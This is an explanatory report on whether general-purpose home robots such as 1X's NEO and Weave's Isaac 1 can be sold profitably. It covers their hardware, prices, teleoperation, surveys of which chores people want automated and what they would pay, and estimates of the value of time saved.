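# The Economics of General-Purpose Home Robots

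## What is a general-purpose home robot, and what can a household buy?

A general-purpose home robot is a mobile machine with at least one arm, designed to do several household chores and to learn new ones. The chores usually include tidying rooms, folding laundry, making beds and putting away dishes. Engineers have shown such machines in laboratories for decades, but households had few to choose from until October 2025. That month 1X, a company that began in Norway in 2014 and now has its headquarters in California, opened orders for a robot called NEO at $20,000. Competitors have since announced prices, some far lower. It is still unclear whether anyone can sell these robots at a price that households will pay and that covers the cost of making and supporting them.

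The definition leaves out most of the machines that people already call robots. A robot vacuum moves around a home by itself, but it does one job, and its engineers could design the whole machine for that job. A general-purpose robot has to work with whatever cupboards, clothes and crockery the household owns.

Industrial robots avoid that difficulty because a factory can put every part in the same place every time. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026), contrasts this with putting a cup in a cupboard at home. The cup, the door, the shelf arrangement and the surrounding space differ from one home to the next. A child or pet may get in the way, and clothing changes shape each time the robot moves it.

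Companion robots do no physical work in the home. The best known is Pepper, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank launched in 2014 with a tablet on its chest and software for reading facial expressions. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes another example from 1X, a factory-reject NEO head with no body that sits on some books in a video and starts a film on request. The head may turn out to be a good product, but without an arm it works like a smart speaker.

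A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human shape, usually with two arms, a torso, a head and two legs. Many humanoids will only ever work in factories, and some home robots look little like people. Isaac 1, from the startup Weave Robotics, rolls on wheels and grips with two claws. The Next Web, in *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers*, calls it purpose-built and contrasts it with general-purpose machines. This report counts Isaac 1 as general-purpose because its list of jobs, though short, covers laundry, beds and clutter.

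### The parts of the machine

An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. It consists of a motor (usually with gears), a sensor that measures the joint's position, and control electronics. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move, and in most robots each degree of freedom means one powered joint. A hinged door has one. A hand needs six to reach any point at any angle, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm with fewer than six joints cannot pick up some cups by the handle. A seventh joint lets the elbow swing out of the way while the hand stays still.

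NEO has seven joints in each arm. Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, lists the manufacturer's figures for the rest of the body: 22 in each hand, six in each leg, three in the neck and two in the spine. These add up to 75 degrees of freedom, the same total that the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 gives in *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026). The hands account for 44 of them and the legs for only 12, so a simpler design would eliminate far more joints by giving up fingers than by giving up legs. The money saved may not be proportional to the number of joints removed, because hip motors, unlike finger motors, have to carry the whole robot.

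NEO's motors move its joints by pulling on tendons, cords that run to the joint from elsewhere in the body, whereas most robots have an actuator at the joint itself. According to 1X's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), this design is why the robot moves gently and gives way when it touches someone. The statement lists the robot's weight as 66 pounds and its carrying capacity as 55 pounds.

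Robot makers complain about hands more than any other part. In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed with one of his engineers that the hand was the main problem with Optimus, the humanoid the company is developing. Musk explained that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin does not heal (Lambert 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). In July 2026, 1X announced a new hand for NEO that has touch sensors, controls how hard it grips, and resists water. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, thought the hardware impressive but still saw no reliable autonomy to go with it. A claw like Isaac 1's avoids much of the wear problem but gives up fine manipulation.

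A robot on wheels stays upright easily but can't climb stairs. A robot on legs can climb them, but it has to balance all the time, and NEO sometimes falls over, as Merritt (2025) noted in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Legs also need expensive actuators, which raise the robot's cost.

These parts are of little use without software that can handle an unfamiliar room. A conventional robot repeats movements programmed in advance, which works as long as nothing has moved. Makers of home robots instead use a neural network, trained on many recorded examples, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. 1X's version, released in January 2026, takes a written instruction, generates a video of how the scene should unfold, and then works out the movements that would produce the predicted frames, as 凤凰网 describes. Owners give the instruction by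 voice or through an app. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) lists Figure, Tesla and Agility Robotics among the other companies that had already demonstrated spoken commands.

Training examples for home robots are scarce, and companies collect them in different ways. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practice tasks. Nori Robotics, a San Francisco startup, leaves some of the teaching to the customer. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes Nori's A3 as a robot that learns tasks and that owners can customize. 1X relies partly on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. If its NEO robot does not know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through the job, and 1X uses the session as training data.

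Teleoperation makes it hard to judge these machines from a video, because a chore done by remote control looks the same as one done by software. NEO did none of the tasks autonomously when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it in 2025, according to Merritt. The division between autonomous and remote-controlled work is clearer for Isaac 1, which folds shirts and shorts by itself but needs a person to take over through its cameras for trousers, as 凤凰网 reported in *家用机器人Isaac 1发布* (2026).

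### What is on offer in December 2026

| Robot and maker | Price | Body | Promised chores | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, 1X | $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months (Merritt) | Humanoid with legs and fingered hands | Folding laundry, organizing shelves, tidying, fetching items, opening the door to guests | Pre-order. 1X promises first deliveries by the end of 2026; none confirmed (Koetsier) |
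| Isaac 1, Weave Robotics | $7,999, or $449 a month | Wheeled base, two arms with claws | Collecting, folding and putting away clothes; making beds; tidying shoes and toys | On order. Deliveries due from September 2026 in California only; start unconfirmed (The Next Web) |
| A3, Nori Robotics | $1,688 | Sold as a humanoid | Tasks that the owner teaches it | Small batches; second batch of 100 planned for fall 2026 (Ghoshal) |
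| Memo, Sunday | No price at its unveiling | Wheeled base, two arms | Clearing tables, loading the dishwasher, folding | Announced in November 2025, with trials in homes to follow |
| Figure 03, Figure | No confirmed price | Humanoid with legs | Laundry, dishes, tidying | Announced. Figure aimed to ship for household use by the end of 2026 (Oitzman); none confirmed |
| Optimus, Tesla | No price | Humanoid with legs | Industrial jobs first | Announced. Deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027 (Lambert) |
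| Iron, XPeng | No household price | Humanoid with legs | Showroom and reception work first | Announced, with no date for homes |

Tuesday Labs also has a home robot, Voxel, on whose price and deliveries reliable information is scarce.

NEO costs twelve times as much as the A3, but its buyer gets a complete humanoid and a company that promises to improve its software. The A3 costs less than many refrigerators, but its owner has to teach it, so it suits a hobbyist better than a busy parent. Ghoshal warns readers in the headline that "maybe it's not for you".

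NEO has by far the largest known order book. 1X reported more than 10,000 orders in the first week, but on August 27, 2026, ten months later, it had yet to deliver a robot to a consumer, according to 凤凰网. The company has since started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, though on November 3 Koetsier still called the robot "upcoming". 1X aims to deliver to its first private customers by the end of the year, now a little under four weeks away, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

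The orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because a customer can reserve a NEO with a $200 deposit. Ten thousand reservations would have brought in about $2 million, compared with the $200 million those customers would owe if they all bought the robot outright. Many of them surely intend to buy, but nobody will know how many until 1X asks for the remaining $19,800.

Isaac 1 is the more likely to be in people's homes already, because the date Weave set for its first deliveries in California has passed, though it is unclear whether the company met it. Customers elsewhere in the United States have to wait until 2027. Nori's planned batch of A3s is its second, so there was presumably an earlier one, but at a hundred robots per batch the A3 is far from a mass product.

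Tesla's schedule has slipped. In October 2025 Musk and Brett Adcock, the founder of Figure, both planned to ship humanoids for household use by the end of 2026. A year later Musk was talking about the end of 2027, and about selling to companies with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. He told investors that the robot's hands, AI and durability all needed more work, including making sure it does not wear out after a month. Tesla has already installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, although parts of the design are still changing.

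There are scattered signs of robots in homes outside this list. SUCCESS magazine wrote in June, in *Home Robots Are Here* (2026), that home robots had started "showing up at front doors" and named Panther, a 176-pound humanoid from UniX AI, but one line in a buyer's guide is weak evidence. A better-described case involves hiring a robot rather than buying one. Tau Robotics offers a humanoid housekeeper for $30 an hour, and a San Francisco woman who tried it thought it did a solid job, according to De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*. A human operator was controlling the robot remotely, so she was mostly paying for a person's labor.

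### The two-sided test

A home robot is commercially viable if enough households will pay a price that covers the maker's full cost.

Demand for home robots depends on households' willingness to pay, the highest price at which each would still buy. This varies between households, so the average is of little use to a maker, which needs to know how many households would pay at least the price it plans to charge. A family that would pay at most $5,000 for a laundry-folding robot is not part of the market for a $20,000 one. Willingness to pay depends largely on how much time the robot saves on housework, minus the time its owner spends instructing and correcting it.

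Estimates of a maker's costs usually start with the bill of materials, the total cost of the parts in one robot. This excludes assembly, warranty repairs, research, distribution and profit, so a robot with $8,000 of parts can easily lose money at a price of $10,000.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that parts cost $8,000 per robot, that assembly, delivery and warranty add $4,000, and that the company spent $400 million on research. At a price of $20,000, each sale leaves $8,000 toward the research, so the company breaks even after 50,000 robots. If only 10,000 households will pay $20,000, it recovers a fifth of its research spending. Cutting the price to $10,000 might bring in ten times as many buyers, but the company would then lose $2,000 on every robot, even before counting research. To sell profitably at the lower price, it needs the cost per robot to fall as production grows. Until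 then, it needs buyers at the high price or investors willing to cover the losses.

A published price does not show that a robot is viable, because investors' money can keep a company selling below cost for years. 1X tried to raise $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation in 2025 but raised less than $500 million, and in August 2026 SoftBank was in talks to buy a majority of the company at a $6 billion valuation, as 凤凰网 reported, citing The Information. NEO's $20,000 price may be above or below what the robot costs to build and support.

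A robot whose price covers its cost still needs buyers. SoftBank manufactured Pepper and placed it in shopping malls, banks and hotels, but steady commercial demand never developed. Production ended in 2020 after about 27,000 units, according to 华尔街见闻.

The same test applies to renting. Over the robot's working life, the monthly fees have to cover everything the maker spends on it, including the wages of the people who take over when it gets stuck.

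## Which chores do people want a robot to do, and what do they say they would pay?

Chengshu Li and colleagues surveyed people about which chores they wanted a robot to do for *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a set of simulated household activities for testing robots. They took about 2,000 activities from time-use surveys and the how-to site WikiHow, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each one. Each activity received fifty ratings.

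Indoor cleaning, including mopping floors and scrubbing bathroom fixtures, ranked first. Makers of home robots have mostly promised other chores. 1X and Weave Robotics both promote laundry and tidying first, and neither lists any bathroom chores.

People also wanted help with much more than cleaning. Li and colleagues measured how unevenly the scores were spread across activities with the Gini index, which is 0 when every activity scores the same and approaches 1 when one activity gets all the points. They got 0.158, which means the scores fall gradually, so a robot that did only the top few chores would miss most of what people said they wanted. This is some support for building general-purpose robots. But respondents gave up nothing by rating a chore highly, and could give every chore a 9. The scores are useful for ranking chores, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone wants a robot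 badly enough to buy one.

### Time or unpleasantness

*Why Automate This?* (Ray, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no link between how long a chore takes and how much people want it automated, even though manufacturers usually sell household appliances as time savers.

Ray and colleagues sorted the BEHAVIOR-1K activities into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which the US government asks people to account for a whole day, activity by activity. This gave them an average time for each category. For feelings, they used a companion survey whose respondents scored three of the previous day's activities from 0 to 6 for happiness, meaning, pain, sadness, stress and tiredness. The researchers then ranked the categories on every measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they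 are unrelated.

People tended to want robots for activities during which they felt less happy (correlation −0.36) or more pain (0.30). The time they spent on an activity was barely correlated with wanting a robot to do it (0.03). People also tended to want robots for activities that were more stressful (0.22) or less meaningful (0.21), but these correlations could easily be due to chance. Sadness and tiredness had little correlation with wanting a robot.

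Americans spend more time preparing food and drink than on any other household activity, but it ranked last of 20 in how much people wanted a robot to do it. Exterior cleaning ranked first, although it was only tenth in time spent. Laundry ranked seventh. Kitchen cleanup ranked second, and it was 18th of the 20 for how happy people are while doing it.

A correlation of −0.36 is moderate and accounts for about 13% of the variation in the rankings. The researchers ran 42 tests, one for each of seven measures in six groups of people, so about two should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and six did. The happiness result is the best supported because it also appears among men and among middle-income people, while the pain result only just passes, and only for the population as a whole.

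Ray and colleagues averaged time over everybody, including people who never do the activity, so golf counts as 0.02 hours a day although people who play spend about three hours on it. A chore that takes up a few households' weekends also looks short, even though those households might be the ones who would pay to be rid of it. The same people did not answer all the surveys, so nobody knows whether people who hate ironing are the ones who want a robot to do it.

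The biggest gap for a maker is at the top of the income scale. Only 2% of the BEHAVIOR-1K respondents whose income the researchers could classify had high incomes, 35 people in all, and none of the correlations was significant for them. People with $20,000 to spend on a robot may have quite different reasons for wanting one. (There is also some confusion about how many people took part. BEHAVIOR-1K gives 1,461, as did an earlier version by Ray and colleagues, but the published paper gives 1,949. The larger number fits better, since fifty ratings for each of 2,000 activities makes 100,000 ratings, and each person gave fifty.)

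Men and women disagreed most about the chores that one sex mostly does, and each sex was keener to automate the chores it does less of. Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher than women did, while women ranked repairs, gardening and heating higher. Ray and colleagues suggest that people may simply want someone or something to do these jobs for them. If so, some of the demand comes from people who would save little of their own time.

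Other surveys agree about cleaning but disagree about many other chores. The polling firm YouGov asked 1,247 US adults about household robots at the end of January 2025, shortly after companies showed prototypes at the CES trade fair. It found that 93% would want a robot to clean floors, 87% to wash dishes, 86% to do laundry and 86% to organize the home. Only 55% wanted one to help care for children or elderly people.

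These percentages almost certainly cover only people who were interested in having a household robot, who made up 38% of the adults in the poll. YouGov does not state who answered the question about chores, but it would be odd for 93% of all adults to want a robot cleaning their floors when only 38% were interested in having one. If the percentages do cover only interested people, about 35% of all adults want a robot to clean floors, 33% to do dishes and 21% to provide care. Interest in having a robot was higher among men (43%) than women (33%), and twice as high among adults under 35 (52%) as among those 55 and over (26%).

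The consulting firm Altman Solon surveyed over 1,000 US consumers for *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025) and listed the five most wanted uses as cleaning, security, cooking, laundry and receiving deliveries. Cooking is third here but last in Ray and colleagues' ranking, probably in part because the questions differed. Altman Solon's category covers help with chopping and basic recipes, while the BEHAVIOR-1K ratings cover many separate activities, some of which people like doing. The evidence on tidying is also mixed, since it does well in the YouGov poll but putting away household items came 18th of 20 in the comparison with time-use data. A maker can be more confident of demand for help with floors, dishes and laundry than with tidying or cooking.

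### One humanoid or several simpler machines

Someone who wants a robot to do the laundry does not necessarily want a humanoid to do it. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (2025), Radka, Layne and Cakmak showed 76 people in the United States and Britain AI-generated pictures of robots helping older adults with eight tasks. For each task there was a humanoid and a special-purpose machine, such as a stairlift or a disc-shaped robot vacuum.

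In the first of two studies, 25 of 40 participants preferred the special-purpose machine for vacuuming and 8 preferred the humanoid. A majority preferred the humanoid only for help with dressing (22 to 13), but more people also preferred it for cooking (17 to 9) and laundry (16 to 12). The remaining participants accepted either or neither. Asked to choose between one humanoid and several special-purpose robots, 45% chose the special-purpose robots and 37.5% chose the humanoid. In the second study, with 36 participants, the gap was wider, at 58% to about 36%, although more people again preferred the humanoid for dressing, cooking and laundry.

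Participants preferred special-purpose machines for vacuuming, climbing stairs, getting around and managing medicines, all jobs for which they can already buy one. No comparable product exists for folding clothes or dressing someone, and the humanoid did better on those tasks. Participants called the humanoid bulky and thought it wasteful for simple jobs. Some disliked its blank black face, which reminded one participant of a security camera.

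These results probably overstate how acceptable people would find both kinds of robot, because the researchers told participants to assume that the robots had passed extensive tests and been approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Even so, 19.5% of the second group found the humanoid unacceptable overall. The researchers also asked a panel of six people with disabilities at a robotics conference, and all six said they would not want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks. The panel was small, but its members knew from experience what needing help is like, while the survey participants were mostly imagining it.

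Altman Solon got the opposite result on shape, with humanoids "by far the most preferred" format for a home robot. Its respondents liked soft-looking designs better than tall, imposing ones like Tesla's Optimus. Altman Solon asked about the best form for a general home robot, whereas Radka and colleagues offered an alternative machine for each job. People may well prefer a humanoid to other general-purpose robots but still prefer a dishwasher to a humanoid that washes dishes.

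### What people say they would pay

About half of YouGov's respondents said they would spend $1,000 or less on a household robot. This group includes the 32% who would spend less than $500 and the 20% who would spend between $501 and $1,000. Another 24% would spend between $1,001 and $5,000. The remaining 24% must include those who would pay more than $5,000 and those who gave no figure.

Income made less difference than one might expect. Among people earning more than $80,000 a year, 37% would pay at most $1,000 and 38% would pay between $1,001 and $5,000. Among those earning $40,000 to $79,999, 8% would pay more than $5,000. Cost was the most common worry (60%), followed by reliability (49%), privacy (48%) and the safety of family members (43%).

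Altman Solon's numbers are a little more encouraging for makers. It found that 69% of consumers would not pay more than $5,000, 25% would not buy at any price, and about 5% would pay $10,000 or more. The 69% may or may not include the 25%, which matters for a robot like Isaac 1, priced at $7,999. If it does, 31% would pay more than $5,000, and roughly a quarter of consumers have a limit between $5,000 and $10,000. If the groups are separate, they add up to 99%, and almost nobody is in that range. The first reading seems too optimistic, given YouGov's 8% among middle earners.

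For NEO, at $20,000, the 5% is a ceiling, since some of those people would stop at $10,000 or $12,000.

Altman Solon also found that 54% of people expected a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and 61% would pay at most $14 for an hour saved. It multiplied these figures to get nearly $5,000 a year, which it called a conservative scenario. The exact product, $4,368, looks more like an upper limit, because six hours and $14 are the top of the range each majority gave. It is also a yearly sum, while the $5,000 most people would pay is a single payment for a machine that should last several years. Taken literally, these answers imply that buyers want the robot to pay for itself in little more than a year. They may expect it to break early, or may not have thought of the purchase that way. Wages and cleaners' prices can help show what an hour saved is really worth.

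A choice experiment estimates what people would pay without asking them to name a price. Researchers show people pairs of products that differ in price and other features, and ask which they would choose. They then use the choices to estimate how much more people would pay for each feature. In 2024, researchers ran a choice experiment with informal caregivers (people who look after a relative or friend without pay), 400 in Hungary and 400 in Poland. The robots differed in appearance, size, function, monthly cost, and whether they had remote monitoring and an emergency call system.

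Caregivers valued help with everyday tasks most. Compared with a robot that helped the person in their care move around, they would pay €372 more a month in Hungary and €402 more in Poland for one that did everyday tasks. For one that did nursing tasks, they would pay €206 more in Hungary and €182 more in Poland. Caregivers disliked robots that looked like animals and preferred medium-sized ones that looked like robots.

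The extra €372 a month for everyday help comes to €4,464 a year, close to the most that Americans say they would pay for the whole machine. One reason the figure is so high is that caregivers have much more to gain from help. They also saw a monthly cost, which is easier to accept than a large sum up front. But only 7% in Hungary and 4% in Poland said they would not hire their chosen robot in real life. It is very hard to believe that over nine in ten would sign a contract, so the ranking of the features is more believable than the amounts.

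### The Japanese experiment on cooking robots

Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026) concluded in *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan* that making robots cheaper would barely increase the number of people who use them. If this held in general, mass production would do little to raise demand.

In a March 2022 survey, 4,951 married people in Japan each read three hypothetical scenarios in which they had to prepare meals and were doing all the work themselves. They could use a robot for at least half an hour, pay a human helper, ask their spouse, or carry on alone. The robot's price ranged from ¥50 to ¥4,500 per half hour, and half an hour of its work saved between 10 and 100 minutes of the respondent's time. Nine other details varied, including wages, working hours, the price of the helper and the age of the youngest child.

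The theory begins with a household that cares only about cost and chooses the option that costs least per minute saved. It would choose a robot that costs ¥200 per half hour and saves 20 minutes (¥10 a minute) over a helper who costs ¥3,000 and saves 100 minutes (¥30 a minute).

Omori and colleagues then allow people to like or dislike the robot for its own sake. They borrow from the economist Gary Becker's theory of discrimination, in which a prejudiced employer behaves as if workers from a minority cost more than their wage. A household that dislikes robots behaves as if the price were

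*P* × (1 − *δ*)

where *P* is the actual price and *δ* is negative. The extra is the "shadow tax". If *δ* is −2, the ¥200 robot feels like a ¥600 robot, its cost per minute rises to ¥30, and the household no longer has a reason to prefer it to the helper.

Cost is far from the only thing people consider. They were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the robot when it was the cheapest option. If they had considered only cost, the increase would have been 100 points.

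To estimate the shadow tax, Omori and colleagues gave each option a score, *a* + *b* × ln(*M*/*P*), where *M* is the time the option saves per unit of time used, *a* is the person's liking for it, which varies from person to person, and *b* is how strongly people respond to value for money. Each person tends to choose the option with the highest score, with some randomness and adjustments for working hours and family. The shadow tax, *δ*, is then 1 − exp(−*a*/*b*).

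They then simulated a subsidy that covers two-thirds of the robot's price. They took the starting price from a survey of experts, who had predicted that a cooking robot would cost ¥15,000 to ¥150,000 a year. That is ¥18.5 to ¥185 per half hour for a couple who cook for the average 404 hours a year. They assumed that the robot would save 9.7 minutes for every half hour of use. At the higher price, 22% of men and 25% of women would use the robot without a subsidy, and another 1.8% of men and 2.0% of women would use it with one. About three-quarters of respondents would refuse it either way. At the lower price, the subsidy added 1.9% of men and 2.2% of women.

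Omori and colleagues attribute the refusals to worries about safety, reliability and privacy. But the size of their shadow tax, *δ*, suggests that something is wrong with the measurement. The median *δ* for a robot was −1,953,752 among men and −55,285 among women. Taken literally, these figures imply that the typical man treats a robot that costs ¥50 per half hour as if it cost about ¥98 million. They attribute the extreme values to a small group with very strong objections, but a small group would have little effect on the median.

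The men's shadow tax of about two million is calculated from their average liking for the robot, −1.721, and their price response *b*, 0.119. Dividing the first by the second, ignoring the minus sign, gives about 14.5, and *e* raised to that power is about two million. If men had disliked robots just as much but responded two and a half times as strongly to price, their shadow tax would have been about 300. The shadow tax is therefore very sensitive to *b*, and there is good reason to think *b* is too low. Respondents had eleven changing details to take in, and anyone who skimmed them and answered from a general feeling about robots would look like someone who did not care about price.

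The other options also had large penalties. The median man's *δ* for a paid human helper was about −1.15 billion, much worse than for the robot. The median woman's *δ* for her own husband's help was −3,426. Some people dislike having strangers in their kitchen, but a dislike of robots can't explain these penalties. The model turns any reluctance to change the starting arrangement, in which the respondent does all the cooking, into a huge penalty.

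The finding about the subsidy is more robust, but it also depends on *b*. Since the score uses the logarithm of price, cutting the price by two-thirds multiplies the odds of choosing the robot by three to the power of *b*, or 1.16 at the overall estimate of 0.136. On its own, that would raise a 22% share to just under 25%, but differences in taste between people reduce the gain to about two points. Omori and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, which relates the choice directly to the logarithm of each price. Its price coefficient of −0.046 implies a gain of about five points from the same subsidy, which is still a weak response to a two-thirds discount. Over the whole range of prices that respondents saw, from ¥4,500 down to ¥50, the gain would be about 21 points.

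The bigger limitation is that the simulated robot was already cheaper than the alternatives before the subsidy. Even at ¥185 per half hour, it cost ¥19 for each minute saved, compared with ¥30 for a man's own time, ¥23 for a woman's and ¥29 for a paid helper. Someone who cared only about cost would already have been using it, and the subsidy could not have changed their choice. People who turned it down presumably had other reasons, so it is not surprising that a subsidy didn't persuade them. At the lower price, the subsidy was worth ¥12 per half hour.

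A $20,000 robot is different because many people who like the idea can't afford it or think it poor value, and a price cut could win them over. As in Japan, though, a substantial group may refuse even a cheap robot that works, and 25% of Altman Solon's American respondents said they would. Japanese households may be unusually reluctant, because only 1.8% of them use paid housekeeping services, which Omori and colleagues link partly to privacy and a do-it-yourself ethos.

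In the experiment's simulation of the higher price without a subsidy, about 11% of men and 5% of women chose a paid human helper, several times the real figure of 1.8%. The comparison is rough, since the simulation covers only cooking and assumes a baby in the house, but it suggests that respondents were more willing to hire help on a questionnaire than Japanese households are in practice.

### Stated demand and actual purchases

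People often say they would pay more for a product than they actually would, which economists call hypothetical bias. Someone who tells a pollster they would pay $5,000 for a robot doesn't have to find the money or give up a holiday, and will usually imagine a robot that works. They may be right to value a reliable machine that does all the laundry at $5,000, and also right not to buy a NEO that needs a remote operator for some of its chores.

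Answers also depend heavily on wording. Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely* reports that in an August 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, 11% said they were likely to buy a robot assistant like Optimus and 73% said they were unlikely to. Half chose "extremely unlikely". Three months later, 65% of Altman Solon's respondents were interested in owning an advanced home robot. Opinion can hardly have changed that much so quickly. People can be interested in owning a robot without being likely to buy one, and Verasight's question named a particular robot from a company that many people have strong feelings about.

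| What US adults said or did | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in owning an advanced home robot | 65% | Altman Solon, November 2025 |
| Interested in a robot to help with household tasks | 38% | YouGov, January 2025 |
| Likely to buy a robot like Optimus | 11% | Verasight, August 2025 |
| Would pay $10,000 or more for a home robot | About 5% | Altman Solon, November 2025 |

Surveys can also understate demand because people are bad at valuing something they have never used, and only 15% of Altman Solon's respondents felt very or extremely familiar with home robots. Altman Solon found that buyers would look to independent reviews and to friends and family, so demand could grow quickly once some households had robots that worked, or collapse if the first owners were disappointed.

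Robot vacuums are the best guide to what people will actually buy. They do the chore people most want a robot to do, cost a small fraction of the price of a humanoid, and have been on sale for over two decades. In 2019 the Consumer Technology Association's *Consumers Want Robotics That Do Household Chores* claimed "nearly universal consumer appeal" for robots that do jobs like vacuuming, window cleaning and lawn mowing. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners*, a poll of 1,070 US adults in May 2025, found that 15% owned a robot vacuum. That is less than half of the roughly 35% who, by the estimate above, would like a robot to clean their floors.

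Price explains only part of this. YouGov also asked which type of vacuum people would most likely choose if price were not a concern. Uprights came first with 28%, and robots got 18%, only three points more than the share who already had one. Respondents could name just one type, and many households own several, so the question may understate how many would take a robot as a second machine. Still, the result fits the Japanese finding that many people are not waiting for a lower price. Most robot vacuums can't climb stairs, and someone has to clear the floor first. A general-purpose robot might overcome both limits.

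Floor-cleaning machines made up 76.7% of all robot installations in 2024, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026). Robot vacuums are the most successful household robots so far, yet about 85% of American homes still don't have one, if adults' answers are a fair guide to homes. A robot that costs many times as much probably won't spread faster unless it is far more useful.

Dishwashers took decades to spread, but most American homes now have one, even though people still have to load and unload it. Builders and landlords install many of them, so many households never had to decide whether a dishwasher was worth the money. Builders and landlords are unlikely to provide home robots soon, because robots aren't part of a kitchen and owners would take them when they moved.

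The orders for NEO are the only sizable evidence about demand for a general-purpose home robot at its real price. If 5% of the roughly 130 million US households would pay $10,000 or more, that is about 6.5 million households. NEO's roughly 10,000 first-week orders are less than 0.2% of that number. The gap is partly because NEO costs twice the survey's $10,000 threshold and many of those households had surely never heard of it. But the orders are only $200 deposits, so actual purchases could be lower.

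Deposits are better evidence than survey answers, because people paid them for a particular robot at a particular price. But if the deposit is refundable, as is usual with such reservations, holding a place in the queue for a year costs perhaps $10 in lost interest. Someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that they will want a NEO when it arrives could sensibly pay that, as could a reviewer, a competitor who wants to take one apart, or a person who hopes to sell their place.

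## How much is the time a robot saves worth?

Survey answers and $200 deposits are a shaky guide to what households will pay, but there is a way to estimate it without asking anyone about robots. A robot that does the laundry gives its owner time, and economists have measured what people pay to save time in other parts of life. On time alone, a robot is worth buying if

52 × *h* × *v* × *L* > *P* + *L* × *m*

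Here *h* is the net hours the robot saves a household each week, *v* is the value of an hour, *L* is the robot's life in years, *P* is its price and *m* is its running cost per year. The left side is the value of all the time the owner gets back, and the right side is everything the owner pays. Rearranging gives the hours a robot has to save:

*h* > *P* / (52 × *v* × *L*) + *m* / (52 × *v*)

A longer life spreads the price over more weeks, but it does nothing about the running cost, which the owner pays again every year.

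### What an hour is worth

The simplest way to value an hour is by the wage, because someone who could work an hour longer gives up an hour's pay to do the washing. Most people can't choose their hours that freely, and governments usually value free time at less than the wage. In 1997, U.S. officials set the value of an hour of personal travel at half of what a typical household earns in an hour, which came to about $14 by 2020 (WOSU, 2020). They use this figure to decide whether a road that saves drivers ten minutes is worth its cost, and they update it as incomes change, as in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016). Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the federal value for local personal travel as $21.80 an hour.

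In *The Value of Time in the United States*, Goldszmidt, List and colleagues (2020) estimated the value of time from people's behavior. Three of the six researchers worked at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which randomly varied the prices and waiting times that customers saw in its app. The first of their two experiments ran for eight weeks from December 2015, in nine cities, with about 720,000 customers. Lyft assigned each customer normal or longer waits and normal, higher or lower prices for the whole experiment. It lengthened waits by an average of 1.6 minutes by removing the nearest drivers from the queue.

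A 1% higher price reduced requests for rides by 0.59%, and a 1% longer wait reduced them by 0.043%. A 1% longer wait therefore had the same effect as a 0.072% higher price. The average ride cost $13.83 and the average wait was 3.08 minutes, so customers treated 1.85 extra seconds of waiting like one extra cent on the fare, or $19.38 an hour. Customers were equally sensitive to waiting in a second experiment in 2017, which had 3.3 million passengers and changed only the waiting times. They responded more strongly when waits were longer, so the tenth minute seems to bother people more than the first.

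This figure may not apply well to housework. Goldszmidt and colleagues varied waits by minutes, and they acknowledge that their results are less informative about hours. Their customers were also traveling, and valued time at more than $24 an hour in weekday rush hours but about $18 on weekends, when people are a little more likely to do housework. Federal guidance counts waiting time at double the usual rate, according to Caltrans, presumably because waiting is unpleasant. Many people find housework unpleasant too, but for those who don't, $19 may be too high.

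Other considerations raise the figure. The $19.38 is in 2015 dollars, and US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since then, so it would be about $27 today. Goldszmidt and colleagues found that the value of time roughly equaled the median wage after tax. *What is a household robot worth?*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter This Week in Robotic Learning, gives median earnings of about $28 an hour before tax, or about $21 after the 25% tax that Goldszmidt and colleagues assumed.

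The newsletter's figure of $19 an hour is sensible, if slightly cautious, for a typical household. Most of Altman Solon's respondents would pay at most $14 for an hour saved, which is closer to the old government rule.

### How many hours there are to save

Interviewers phoned about 6,100 people aged 15 and over during 2025 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The table converts the daily averages in the Bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities* to weekly figures for a household of two average adults.

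| Chore | Hours a day per person | Hours a week for two adults | Value a year at $19 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food and drink | 0.56 | 7.8 | $7,700 |
| Interior cleaning | 0.33 | 4.6 | $4,600 |
| Laundry | 0.17 | 2.4 | $2,400 |
| Kitchen cleanup | 0.15 | 2.1 | $2,100 |
| Putting away household items | 0.03 | 0.4 | $400 |

Most robots offered in 2026 are advertised as doing some of the last four chores, which take a two-adult household about 9.5 hours a week. These chore times are averages, and they vary widely between people. Women spend almost four times as long on laundry as men, and only 16% of people do any laundry on a given day.

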